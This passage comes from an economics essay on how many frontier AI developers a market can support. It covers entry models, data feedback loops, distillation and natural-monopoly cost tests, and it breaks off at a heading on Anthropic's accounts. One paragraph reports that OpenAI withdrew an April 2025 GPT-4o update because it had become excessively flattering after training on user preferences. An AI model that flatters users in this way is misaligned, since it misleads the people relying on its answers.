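The number of firms a market can support depends on how their products differ. Polo compares a model by Steven Salop, in which tastes lie around a circle and each firm competes with its two neighbours, with a *logit* model, in which every customer has a random liking for each product. On the circle, new firms enter between existing ones, so products grow more alike and prices fall towards cost. In the logit model, a new product is never a near copy of an old one, and firms keep a markup however many of them there are. If the number of customers grows eightfold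 and entry costs stay the same, the number of firms doubles on the circle but rises almost eightfold in a large logit market.

A market that gains firms easily can also lose them easily. Suppose each model starts with six firms and, as in the Cournot example, the number of customers doubles and the entry cost triples every year. After four years, the circle still has room for three firms, while the logit market can't quite support two. Differentiation gives developers some protection against price wars, but it doesn't necessarily protect them against training costs that keep growing faster than the market.

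AI models differ in quality as well as character. Smolin predicts that when a cheap open-weight competitor arrives, people who get little value from AI will switch to it, and those who get a lot will stay with the premium model. The premium developer's best response is to cut prices for the users in between. It loses part of the market but keeps its margin on the rest, so it does much better than it would under Bertrand competition.

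It is less certain whether the differences will last. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers who divide their investment among capabilities such as mathematics, coding and science, each trying to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. It scores the similarity of two developers by the angle between their capability profiles, with a score of 1 if both have the same mix of strengths. Diminishing returns can make their performance converge, which on its own would move the industry closer to Bertrand's price war. The paper also finds that usage was spreading out across developers, so greater similarity had not sent everyone to one supplier. But the model takes the number of developers as given and assumes they pursue wins rather than profits, so it can't show how many of them could pay for their next training run.

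### A single firm with little power

Even if only one developer survived, the threat of entry might hold its price down to average cost, as in Baumol, Panzar and Willig's theory of contestable markets. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and $20 a year to serve each of 100 million customers. Training comes to $10 a customer, so the developer breaks even at $30. If it charged $35, a newcomer could offer the same service for $32, make a quick profit and leave.

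Such hit-and-run entry requires a newcomer that has the same technology as the incumbent, can recover its investment when it leaves, and can win customers before the incumbent cuts its price. Korinek and Vipra called frontier AI contestable because xAI had caught up so quickly, but they used the word more loosely, to mean that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. xAI's rise proved that a very rich founder could get in, but not that xAI could recover its money if it left. A failed developer can sell its chips, but it can't recover what it spent on months of computing for a model no one wants. An incumbent can also change its prices in a day, while a newcomer needs months to train a rival model.

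The theory fits much better one step behind the frontier. A company can rent chips by the hour, offer an open-weight model and stop when the business no longer pays. It has little to lose because it didn't train the model. Anyone who charges far above cost for a model of that quality invites this kind of competition. Goldstein and Salib expect *fast following* to continue indefinitely, with rivals matching a leading model some months later at much lower cost. If they are right, a lone frontier developer could charge high prices only for whatever its newest model does better. But someone would still have to train and release the open models, and hosting companies that earn only a thin margin can't pay for that.

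### Models built for the AI industry

Economists have begun to model this market, but they mostly fix the number of developers in advance. In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) work out how a developer should price its services when it can't observe how much each customer values them. The best menu combines fixed fees with charges for use, much like the plans AI companies sell. The model assumes a single seller, so it doesn't address whether the market will end up with only one.

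*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies competition between two developers. Its November 2026 version has an incumbent, an entrant whose model arrives in a second period, and a *deployer*, a company that adapts a developer's model for its own users. The incumbent sets a fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much information, tooling and access it provides. Openness makes its model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more. But some of what the incumbent publishes also makes the entrant's model easier to adapt.

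Meanwhile the deployer learns by using the incumbent's model, and much of that experience would be useless with another. The incumbent's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is. When it is weak, keeping the deployer isn't worthwhile, so the incumbent opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave in the second period. Xu and colleagues call this strategy "Harvest". When learning is stronger, the incumbent chooses "Defend", keeping the fee high and restricting openness to make switching harder. When it is stronger still, the incumbent chooses "Dominate", lowering the fee so that the deployer gains enough experience to stay, even though the model is more open than under "Defend".

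One consequence is an "openness trap", which can arise when a government requires full openness from an incumbent that would otherwise have chosen Dominate. The rival's model becomes so easy to adopt that the incumbent stops trying to keep the deployer and raises its fee. The deployer then adapts the model less at first, and this loss can outweigh the later benefit of easier switching. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to other models.

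This is a good account of how an incumbent might keep a customer without having a better product. It shows that a low fee can be part of a plan to keep a rival out, which is another reason not to treat low prices as proof of healthy competition. But fixed costs play a minor part. In an appendix, the entrant can decide whether to enter, but the model never has more than two developers, so it can't be used to predict whether a market will support two or five.

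### Amodei's forecast of three or four

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would not be a monopoly and would probably end up like cloud computing, with "three, maybe four" players. Entry takes enormous capital and rare skills, and investors know that one more competitor will reduce the profits they hope for. Amodei used Cournot's model to explain why margins wouldn't fall to zero, and added that AI models differ from each other more than cloud services do.

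Amodei runs one of the likely survivors and had told investors to expect profits from 2028, so he has an interest in the forecast. In his stylised example, the industry spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on inference. The inference brings in $150 billion, which leaves a profit of $50 billion and implies a gross margin of two thirds. In the simple Cournot model, three identical firms would have a gross margin of only one third. They would spend $2 of every $3 of revenue on inference, and if they spent another $2 on training they would lose money. For three firms to profit while spending as much on training as on inference, their products must differ a good deal, or customers must be less sensitive to price than the simple model assumes.

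Patel objected that there were already three leading firms and none was making a profit. Amodei replied that each model could be profitable while its developer lost money. A model might cost $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run for inference, and bring in $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. But in the same year the developer spends $10 billion on the next model. Amodei expects the losses to end when training costs level off, since compute can't keep tripling every year in an economy that grows by 10 or 20 percent.

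Costs must level off eventually, but the number of developers that survive depends on when. In the Cournot table, four firms would remain if costs levelled off after two years, but only two if they levelled off after four. Amodei also believes that returns to compute are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of capability. If customers value each of these gains equally, Sutton's β rises as models improve, and the market can gradually support more developers.

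Bankruptcy could leave fewer developers than the market could support. Entry models usually assume that companies forecast demand correctly, but Amodei described having to buy compute long before knowing how much of it customers would use. A developer that buys compute for a huge rise in revenue could go bankrupt if the rise comes even a year late.

Amodei suggested that the forecast could be wrong if AI systems become able to build AI systems, because the skill that now keeps newcomers out might then spread to everyone, leaving no developer with a lasting advantage. Patel thought this plausible because advances in AI methods already spread unusually fast. In Korinek and Vipra's intelligence feedback loop, the same ability puts one company far ahead. The two arguments differ on whether everyone can use the best AI researchers once they are software, or only the company that trained them.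 Models with a single fixed cost for every firm can't settle this, because they assume that all firms have the same know-how.

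## Economic models of user data: when a lead grows and when it closes

If developers can learn from their customers, those with more customers can gain more know-how. In *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, Schrepel and Pentland (2023) applied the idea of a data feedback loop to chatbots seven months after ChatGPT appeared. In this loop, the developer trains its model further on records of users' requests and reactions. More revenue strengthens the loop because the developer can pay for larger training runs and for licences to databases such as Reddit's.

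The loop can break at several points. Hagiu (2024) notes in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* that a search engine learns from its users automatically, because what they do with the results clearly signals what they wanted. A chatbot may not get such a clear signal, since someone who gets a wrong answer about a tax form may just close it. Developers have therefore added thumbs-up buttons and choices between two answers, but these require extra work from users, and staff still have to clean and process the feedback.

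Even if every step works, the leader faces diminishing returns to data, as Varian pointed out. How much they shrink its advantage depends on the learning curve, which relates a product's quality to the amount of data used to develop it.

### A worked learning curve

Suppose a product's quality is 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of data records its maker has. With 100 records quality is 0.9, and with 10,000 it is 0.99, so a hundredfold lead in data gives a quality advantage of 0.09. Later the laggard has 10,000 records and the leader has 1,000,000. The leader still has a hundred times as much data, but its quality advantage is now only 0.009.

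If quality here means the share of answers that are right, customers who ask single questions will soon stop noticing the difference, but those who want long jobs done may notice it more. The last column below shows the chance of finishing a 100-step job if errors are independent and a single error ruins the job.

| Data, n | Quality, 1 − 1/√n | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
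| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.366 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.905 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |

On this measure, the value of the hundredfold lead starts at 0.37, rises to 0.54, and falls to 0.09 only when the laggard has a million records. A commercial lead can therefore keep growing for a long time despite diminishing returns to data.

For the gap to close, the laggard also has to keep some customers. Suppose the leader collects 90 records a month and the laggard 10. After one month the quality gap is 0.21. After 100 months it is 0.02, even though the leader's surplus of records has grown from 80 to 8,000. But if every customer moves to the better product after the first month, the laggard stays at 10 records and the gap widens to 0.31, even with the same learning curve.

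### How a firm with less data can win

A laggard with no customers could still cut its price. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020; later version in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, 2023), Hagiu and Wright work out when this would be profitable. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete on price in every period. Customers value a firm's product at s + f(N), where s is the product's value without any learning, N is the number of periods in which the firm has already made sales, and f is the firm's learning curve. Customers all choose the better deal, so one firm serves everybody in each period and only that firm learns.

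To find the winner, compare what each firm's learning would be worth if it served the market from now on:

L = (1 − δ)[f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …].

This is a weighted average of the firm's present and future learning, with δ again measuring how much next period counts relative to this one. The entrant wins if its s + L is at least as large as the incumbent's. The firm that wins the first period keeps winning, because it continues to learn while its rival doesn't.

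Suppose s is the same for both firms. The incumbent has finished learning, and its data add 10 to the value of its product. The entrant's data add nothing in the first period, 6 in the second and 12 from the third on. If δ is 0.9, L is 10 for the incumbent and 10.26 for the entrant, so the entrant takes the market even though its product is far worse at first. If a unit costs 15 to supply, the entrant charges 5 in the first period, 11 in the second and 17 from then on. If δ is 0.8, the entrant's L is only 8.64, and the incumbent keeps the market because the entrant's later profits would not make up for its early losses.

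A data lead protects an incumbent less if the entrant learns faster, can ultimately learn more, and has patient investors. If both firms have the same learning curve and start with equally good products, the one with more data always wins. Diminishing returns don't change that result, but they reduce the other advantages a firm needs to overcome a data lead. On the 1 − 1/√n curve, a firm with 10,000 records facing a leader with a million needs an advantage in product quality of at most 0.009 from another source, such as a better training method.

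Many learning curves are flat at the start as well as at the end, because a little data is no use. Hagiu and Wright find that such an S-shaped curve changes who benefits from a shared improvement, such as a new public dataset. If neither firm has enough data to learn anything yet, the improvement helps the leader, which will now reach the steep part of the curve sooner. If both are already on the steep part, it helps the laggard, because the leader's advantage will not last as long.

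Customers may gain little from this learning. In the numerical example, the entrant's product ends up worth 2 more than the incumbent's, but customers pay 2 more for it. In general, the winner in this model can charge for everything it learns beyond what its rival could offer. The firm that creates more total value still wins, so the result is efficient even though that firm keeps the gain.

The model can't be used to predict how many developers will survive. It assumes that one firm serves everyone and that staying in business costs nothing, so the losing firm can wait indefinitely.

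### Learning about everyone and learning about one person

Hagiu and Wright call the loop described so far *across-user learning*, because each customer benefits from what the firm learned from the others. In *within-user learning*, the firm learns about one customer and improves the product for that customer alone. For example, an assistant that learns how an accountant likes spreadsheets laid out does not become more useful to a novelist.

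The same condition determines which firm wins under across-user and within-user learning, but within-user learning is less profitable when customers think ahead. They know that leaving will get harder, so they demand a lower price before settling in. If customers don't think ahead, the firm doesn't have to offer this discount and earns as much as it would from across-user learning. The discount is probably small for consumer chatbots, because few people choose an assistant based on what it will know about them in three years.

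When a product learns both from each user's own data and from other people's, it can acquire a true network effect, even if it is free. Each person expects to become attached to one product, so they want to pick the one that other people's data will improve. If everyone assumes that the others will stay with the incumbent, everyone stays, even when the entrant's product is better. Hagiu and Wright suggest that Google's search engine probably benefits from this, although Bing is free to try. In *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, they nevertheless judge that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and lock customers in less.

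*Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* (Hagiu and Wright, 2025) turns to AI. Hagiu had already applied the distinction between across-user and within-user learning to language models in a 2024 talk. A business can buy a customised model that improves as its staff use it, with a promise that nothing will leak into the developer's general model. That promise rules out across-user learning from some of the most valuable customers but still allows within-user learning. The developer gets a customer who is hard for rivals to poach, but that customer's use doesn't improve the model for anyone else.

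### When the market tips

*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In its model, user data lower the cost of improving a product, whereas in Hagiu and Wright's they improve the product directly. This difference removes the limit on what a leader can gain.

Two firms offer a free service and earn money from advertising. If they are equally good, each has half the users, and a quality gap of 0.6 gives the better one 80 percent. They take turns to invest. A firm whose market share was D in the previous period pays

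γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

to raise its quality by x. Here γ is the general difficulty of improvement and α is the importance of user data. If α is 0.5, the data-related part of the cost is 0.1 per unit of quality for a firm with 80 percent of users and 0.4 for a rival with 20 percent. The leader therefore invests more, its share rises, and its next improvement is cheaper still.

In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, almost any initial gap between the two firms eventually gives one of them the whole market. They prove an upper limit on the range of initial gaps that avoid this. With γ at 1 and α at 0.5, both firms can keep some users throughout 20 turns only if the initial gap falls within a band less than 0.22 wide, out of a possible range of 2. Over 40 turns, the band is less than 0.024 wide.

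Innovation then stops, because the losing firm knows that the leader could match any improvement at lower cost. It gives up, and the leader no longer has a reason to spend. A dominant firm can also use its data to enter a neighbouring market and tip that one too. Radsch (2026) makes a related argument about generative AI in *Layered Data Layered Power*: a large technology company's user, licensed, public and synthetic data reinforce one another, so regulators who study one product at a time miss much of the company's power.

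The tipping result depends on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that with a limit, a laggard that kept some customers would catch up, as on the 1 − 1/√n curve. A fixed task such as transcribing speech has a limit, because a transcript can't be better than perfect. AI as a whole is harder to classify because developers keep finding new tasks for it. Chat logs from 2023 contain few examples of software agents carrying out long jobs, so each new use may start a new learning curve, on which the company with the most users improves fastest at first. But old logs are then worth less, which gives a newcomer a chance it doesn't have in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model.

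### Whether rivals can buy the data

A lagging firm that can buy data may not need customers to supply it. Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, surveys the economics of AI markets and concludes that trade in data is a key factor in whether market power appears and lasts. The survey distinguishes *training data*, which are used to build the model, from *input data*, which the finished model needs each time it makes a prediction, such as today's traffic for a route planner or a customer's own files for an assistant.

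Training data mainly affect whether a new firm can enter the market. An incumbent could sell copies of its training data at almost no cost, but Gans points out that it may refuse because the buyer could use them to replace the incumbent. Sharing input data changes how hard existing firms compete, but not how many competitors there are.

In Gans's survey, the feedback loop can help entrants as well as incumbents. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans posted a summary of the paper written by the AI model Claude. The summary describes a start-up with a poor archive that catches up by learning from its own active users. Under Hagiu and Wright's condition, this could work only if the start-up's learning curve is steep enough to make up for its late start. The start-up also needs a way to reach those first users, which is difficult if an incumbent has built its own AI into a popular platform.

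Several organisations question whether data are a barrier to entry in AI. In a Mercatus Center paper, *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry*, Abbott and Marar (2026) say that developers can get training data from open sources or thriving commercial markets. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told the US Justice Department that worries about data network effects shielding AI incumbents may be unwarranted. Charles River Associates' *Contested Ground* (2025) finds that the powerful feedback loops of search and social media seem largely absent from generative AI.

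Mercatus and ICLE usually argue for restraint in regulation, and Charles River Associates sells economic advice to companies in antitrust disputes. The academic work has such ties too. Gans discloses antitrust consulting through Charles River Associates and financial links to AI start-ups, according to *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence (Gans, 2024/2026)*, a summary of the survey on progress.org. These interests don't make the claims wrong, but they are a good reason to examine them closely.

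Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) report in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that AI labs are exhausting public data and buying private collections in deals worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars. A newcomer that can overcome a data lead by buying data still has to find the money, so the data become one more fixed cost. An archive of forum posts is also a poor substitute for records of how a rival's customers use its product, and an active market in such archives is weak evidence that anyone can buy those usage records.

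### Whether user data still matter

All of these models assume that customers' data improve the product. Goldstein and Salib think this is no longer how AI advances. They write that until late 2024, developers improved frontier models mostly by training on more human-made text, but that the most important method is now *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Engineers build a virtual environment full of hard problems, ideally with answers that a computer can check. The model tries each problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. Progress then depends on good environments, they argue, and user data are "to a first approximation, irrelevant".

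Goldstein and Salib add that too much user data can do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which they take as a sign that training on users' preferences can quickly make a model worse. The episode is good evidence against treating a thumbs-up as proof of a good answer, but much weaker evidence against learning from whether a customer's program ran.

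Reinforcement learning needs realistic tasks and a way to score the results, and customers can supply both. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it had trained its autocomplete model by reinforcement learning on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. However, autocomplete is a narrow product with an unusually clear feedback signal, so the result is weak evidence of how much a frontier model would gain from the same method.

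Developers of frontier models evidently expect to gain something from user data. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on the chats and coding sessions of users who allow it, and keep those records for up to five years. A company wouldn't risk annoying customers over data it considered worthless. But storage is cheap, and a developer may collect records long before it knows how to use them.

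Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could become important again as reinforcement learning spreads to work that is hard to simulate. Their example is a model that learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. They doubt that "user data" would be the right term, since the developer might have to pay the person. That is a strong point against the feedback loop, because any well-funded rival could also hire electricians, however few users it had. The loop remains important only where customers reveal things that hired experts and artificial tasks can't reproduce affordably. Rare failures in real companies' software are a plausible case, but nobody has published a good measurement of their value to a frontier developer.

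Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations when it answers. In Gans's terms, these conversations are input data, and in Hagiu and Wright's, they produce within-user learning. A rival can't replace them by building better environments, because no environment contains what a particular person has told ChatGPT, so Goldstein and Salib's argument doesn't apply to lock-in from stored memory.

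How strongly memory holds users depends on what they can take with them when they leave. A user can easily copy a page of stated preferences into another assistant, but not years of corrections and half-finished projects. Activity logs raise a further difficulty, Hagiu notes, because they contain the provider's data as well as the customer's. Memory also does not stop a rival from winning people who have never used an assistant, and someone who regularly uses two assistants builds up a history with both. Market data are needed to show how often customers switch or use several models.

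### Copying the leader's answers

Rivals can also learn indirectly from a leader's customers, through the model those customers helped to improve. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest.

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, can work better than reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model compared the two methods on a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. The smaller model solved 47 percent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics contest after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent after training instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but the method is the same when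 the stronger model belongs to a competitor. That month, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid.

Distillation weakens the case for a growing lead in both models. In Hagiu and Wright's model, it moves the entrant up its learning curve without any sales. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, users respond to quality immediately, so a firm that copied the leader's quality would regain half the market and half the new data. The leader could pull ahead again, but each round of copying would erase its lead.

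Rivals that expect to copy the leader may also compete less on price. Hagiu and Wright consider an incumbent that might have to share its data, a remedy that some economists favour. An entrant that expects the data soon has less reason to win market share with low prices, and one that is certain to receive the data at the end of the period offers no subsidy. The same reasoning applies to an entrant that expects to distil the leader's next model. Customers could pay more until the copy arrives and less afterwards.

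Rivals can copy only what the leader's model reveals. They can't copy the stored memories that discourage individual users from switching, and the leader can make its model harder to copy by hiding the model's reasoning or closing suspicious accounts. Keeping the best model private protects it best, but the developer then collects no user data from it.

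## Cost and investment records: is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

Even if user data gave the leader no advantage, one developer might still end up alone in the market because it could serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Economists now rarely claim this about a new industry. McNish (2026), in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, reviews 150 years of thinking on the subject and finds that no new technology has been added to the list of natural monopolies since the 1930s.

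Frontier AI looks like a good candidate for natural monopoly by the older standard, which is economies of scale over the whole range of demand. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* traces this standard to Paul Samuelson's 1948 textbook.

### RAND's five criteria

In 2024 Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, evaluated the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They drew up general criteria for natural monopoly, adapted them to the way companies develop foundation models and applied them to the market at the time. They looked at pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini rather than the products other companies build on them. Coggle's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, an outline of their report, lists the criteria as product homogeneity,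 economies of scale, sunk costs, network effects and economies of scope.

Frontier AI has economies of scale and large sunk costs. Vipra and Korinek thought it also had economies of scope, meaning that one company could make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies could.

The other two criteria fit less well. Network effects in AI depend mostly on user data, whose value is in doubt. The products also aren't homogeneous, and the natural-monopoly test works poorly when customers want different things, because it compares one firm with several firms making the same thing. Goldstein and Salib point out that some people find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and that customers may be happy to pay for both.

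In their RAND report, Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk classed training compute, training data and research as fixed costs, and inference as a less important variable cost. Inference has since become one of a developer's largest costs, so fixed costs are a smaller share of the total. Goldstein and Salib object that the report came out before DeepSeek's cheap models and before reinforcement learning became the main way to improve a model.

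### Narechania's case for subadditive costs

Narechania made the fullest legal case for natural monopoly in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, months before ChatGPT appeared. Training has a high fixed cost and answering each query costs little, so the average computing cost of a query should keep falling as queries increase. Narechania concluded that such machine-learning applications "seem computationally subadditive". OpenAI's GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. A training cost of $100 million adds 10 cents per query when spread over a billion queries, but only a tenth of a cent over 100 billion.

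The problem with this argument is that it applies to almost all software. Narechania recognized this and conceded that ordinary software's fixed costs are "in absolute terms, not all that high" compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid. Competition between software firms therefore wastes less money than competition between electricity companies would, even if both markets are natural monopolies. The case for treating AI differently from other software depends on its fixed costs being unusually large.

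Narechania's later work makes a somewhat different claim. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) finds concentration at several layers of the AI supply chain and traces it to the structure of the technology. In the TalksOnLaw interview *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, Narechania argues that rising costs may lead to natural monopoly or to natural oligopoly, a market with room for only a few firms. Natural oligopoly fits much better with a frontier where three or four developers compete.

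### The test on real figures

Goldstein and Salib give rough figures for OpenAI. Training GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion and inference for all of ChatGPT's users perhaps $5 billion, while the company expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. They conclude that the fixed cost of training is too small relative to revenue to keep competitors out.

The same figures also allow a direct test of subadditivity. If one firm serves all the customers, it spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on inference, or $6 billion in total. If two firms each train an equally good model and serve half the customers, each spends $1 billion on training and $2.5 billion on inference, for a combined $7 billion. Splitting the market therefore raises the total cost by 17 percent. If training cost $10 billion, one firm would spend $15 billion and two would spend $25 billion, or 67 percent more.

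In general, write F for the fixed cost and V for the total cost of inference. Serving the market with n firms instead of one raises the total cost by

(n − 1) × F/(F + V).

With two firms, the penalty equals the fixed share of a single firm's costs. It is 50 percent with four firms under Goldstein and Salib's figures.

The penalty is above zero whenever F is, provided that each answer costs the same to produce however many the firm sells. Any business with a fixed cost and a constant cost per unit, such as the maker of a crossword app, passes the strict test. In that sense frontier AI is almost certainly a natural monopoly, despite the title of Goldstein and Salib's essay. The dispute is over how large the penalty is, how long it lasts and what customers get in return.

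Goldstein and Salib suggest one way an industry could fail the test. Once the first ping-pong factory is full, a second firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. This reasoning applies to data centres but not to training, because a developer can copy its finished model to a new data centre for almost nothing, whereas a second developer has to train its own. Frontier AI would fail the strict test only if the cost per answer rose as one developer grew, as it does in Joskow's example.

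A small penalty may be well worth paying. ChatGPT has over 900 million users, so a second $1 billion training run would cost about $1.11 per user. Many people would pay that to have a choice of assistant. Competition might also push developers to run their models more efficiently. If it cut inference costs by 20 percent, from $5 billion to $4 billion, two firms would spend $6 billion in total, the same as a monopolist. But if training cost $10 billion, two firms would spend $20 billion on training alone, while a monopolist would spend $15 billion in total, so no saving on inference could make up the difference.

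Two developers may also discover things that one wouldn't. Goldstein and Salib argue that even leading experts are bad at forecasting which methods will work, so the only way to find out is to let many companies make large bets. If two laboratories each have an independent 30 percent chance of finding a much better training method this year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent. The second laboratory adds less if both hire from the same small group of researchers and try the same ideas.

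### Cheap followers

The test assumes that the second firm's model is as good as the first's. Goldstein and Salib's best argument is that a slightly worse model is far cheaper. If a follower pays a tenth of the leader's $1 billion, the two firms together spend $6.1 billion, and the penalty drops from 17 percent to less than 2 percent.

They give two reasons why following the leader is cheap. One is that a model's performance rises as a power law of its training compute, and doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If doubling takes a thousand times as much, a model trained with a tenth of the leader's compute still reaches 79 percent of the leader's performance. The same law makes leading expensive, since ten times the compute improves performance by only 26 percent.

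The other reason is that training methods keep improving. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. But it also found that the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months. A follower's costs depend on both trends.

Suppose the leader's newest model costs $1 billion and the best model eight months ago cost $500 million. Better methods have since halved the cost of matching the older model, so a follower eight months behind pays $250 million, a quarter of what the leader now spends. Epoch's range for the halving time was about five to fourteen months, which puts the follower's share between a sixth and a third. Falling compute prices would reduce the follower's cost a little further. INET reported that the compute used in frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year, faster than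 the 3.1-fold growth in training costs that Korinek and Vipra (2024) cite. If both are right, a unit of compute got about a quarter cheaper each year.

A follower therefore spends much less than the leader, but its costs grow just as fast. If these trends continue for two years, the leader will pay $8 billion and a follower still eight months behind will pay $2 billion, twice what the leader pays today. Fast following can last only if followers' income or subsidies grow as fast as their costs.

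Goldstein and Salib miss this partly because of how they use a comparison with railways. They imagine a nineteenth century in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months. A competitor could wait a few years, duplicate the first line at a small fraction of its cost and compete on price, and the waste from duplication would soon be trivial. On their assumption, duplicating $1 billion of track would cost $125 million after two years and about $16 million after four.

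Railway track laid in 1880 could still carry trains in 1884, but few customers would pay much for a four-year-old AI model. The first developer therefore has to keep training new models, each more expensive than the last. The waste from duplicating any one model shrinks quickly, but the waste from having two developers at the frontier recurs with each generation and grows if training costs do.

Historical cases give some support to both sides of the debate over how long a cost advantage lasts. Narechania cites the new competition that long-haul trucks brought to railways and wireless telephones brought to landlines. In a textbook that Goldstein and Salib quote, Viscusi and colleagues conclude that permanent natural monopolies are probably rare. In their railway example, however, the cost advantage dates from the late 1800s and trucks eroded it only in the 1920s, so an AI monopoly that lasted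 as long would still count as temporary to an economist.

### What DeepSeek's $5 million paid for

Goldstein and Salib's main example of a developer catching up cheaply is DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from late 2024. It far outperformed GPT-4, and DeepSeek reported a training cost of just over $5 million. V3 came 21 months after GPT-4 and, on Goldstein and Salib's own figures, cost about a twentieth as much, though they write that it came a year later and cost a tenth as much. At Epoch's rate of improvement, matching GPT-4 after 21 months should have cost about $16 million, so DeepSeek either did much better than the trend or counted fewer of its costs.

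DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 covers only the chip time in the final training run, which was 2.8 million hours priced at $2 an hour. It leaves out salaries and the company's earlier research and experiments. The $294,000 that DeepSeek gave in 2025 for its R1 reasoning model covers only the further training that turned V3 into R1. It is also unclear what the GPT-4 figure covers, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in passing without a breakdown.

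Some critics object that the cost comparison leaves out research. Goldstein and Salib fairly reply that OpenAI had research costs too, so including them for both companies may not change the comparison much. They also say that anyone can now reproduce a V3-level model for about $5 million because DeepSeek has already done the research, but this is true only of a team that already has the skills, the data and access to the chips.

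Most companies don't need to reproduce V3 because they can download it. If ten hosting companies offer it, the market still pays for training only once. In Goldstein and Salib's example, the 17 percent penalty then falls to zero, as long as someone keeps funding open models.

### The price of o3 and GPT-5

Goldstein and Salib compare two OpenAI prices as evidence of how competitive AI already is. They write that o3, OpenAI's best public model in January 2025, cost $10 per million input tokens, and that GPT-5, a better model, cost $1.25 in August. That would be an eightfold fall in about eight months.

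OpenAI's price history is different. In January it released only the smaller o3-mini. The full o3 arrived in April at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and in June OpenAI cut those prices to $2 and $8. GPT-5 came out in August at $1.25 and $10, which was 38 percent cheaper than o3's reduced price for input and 25 percent more expensive for output. Most of the eightfold fall in the input price came from the June cut, when o3 had already been trained.

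The right comparison for January is o1, which cost $15 for input and $60 for output. From o1 to GPT-5, the input price fell twelvefold and the output price sixfold, so Goldstein and Salib's broader point still holds despite their mistake. But these prices are weak evidence about natural monopoly, because OpenAI could have cut them through cheaper inference or a thinner profit margin, without any change in the cost of training.

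### What the $1 billion leaves out

The $1 billion figure for GPT-5 is a guess. The headline of the article that Goldstein and Salib cite for it gives $500 million per training run, so $1 billion would cover two runs. Their source for the cost of inference is no more reliable. According to its headline, OpenAI's training and inference together could cost $7 billion in 2024, and the $5 billion also given there is the company's expected loss.

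A more detailed Epoch estimate from October 2025 put OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute at about $7 billion, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments, unreleased models and other research rather than to the final training runs of released models. These costs are fixed, because OpenAI would have had to run the same experiments with half as many customers.

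A model's short life also raises fixed costs. If each model costs $1 billion to train and lasts six months, training costs $2 billion a year.

| Annual costs, in billions of dollars | Fixed | Inference | One firm | Two firms | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib's figures | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 17% |
| The same, with two models a year | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 29% |
| The same, with $10 billion for training | 10 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 67% |
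| OpenAI's compute in 2024, Epoch's estimate | 5 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 71% |

By Epoch's estimate, OpenAI was in a worse position in 2024 than Goldstein and Salib's hypothetical company with a $10 billion training run. This seriously weakens their claim that fixed costs are small compared with running costs, at least for that year.

The 71 percent is probably too high as a measure of waste. A growing company does research for the customers it expects next year, so comparing that research with this year's inference exaggerates its weight. Two laboratories also don't run all the same experiments, and when one publishes or leaks a new result, the other saves money. But it would be odd to count only final training runs as fixed costs, which makes the penalty look so small.

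### Anthropic's accounts

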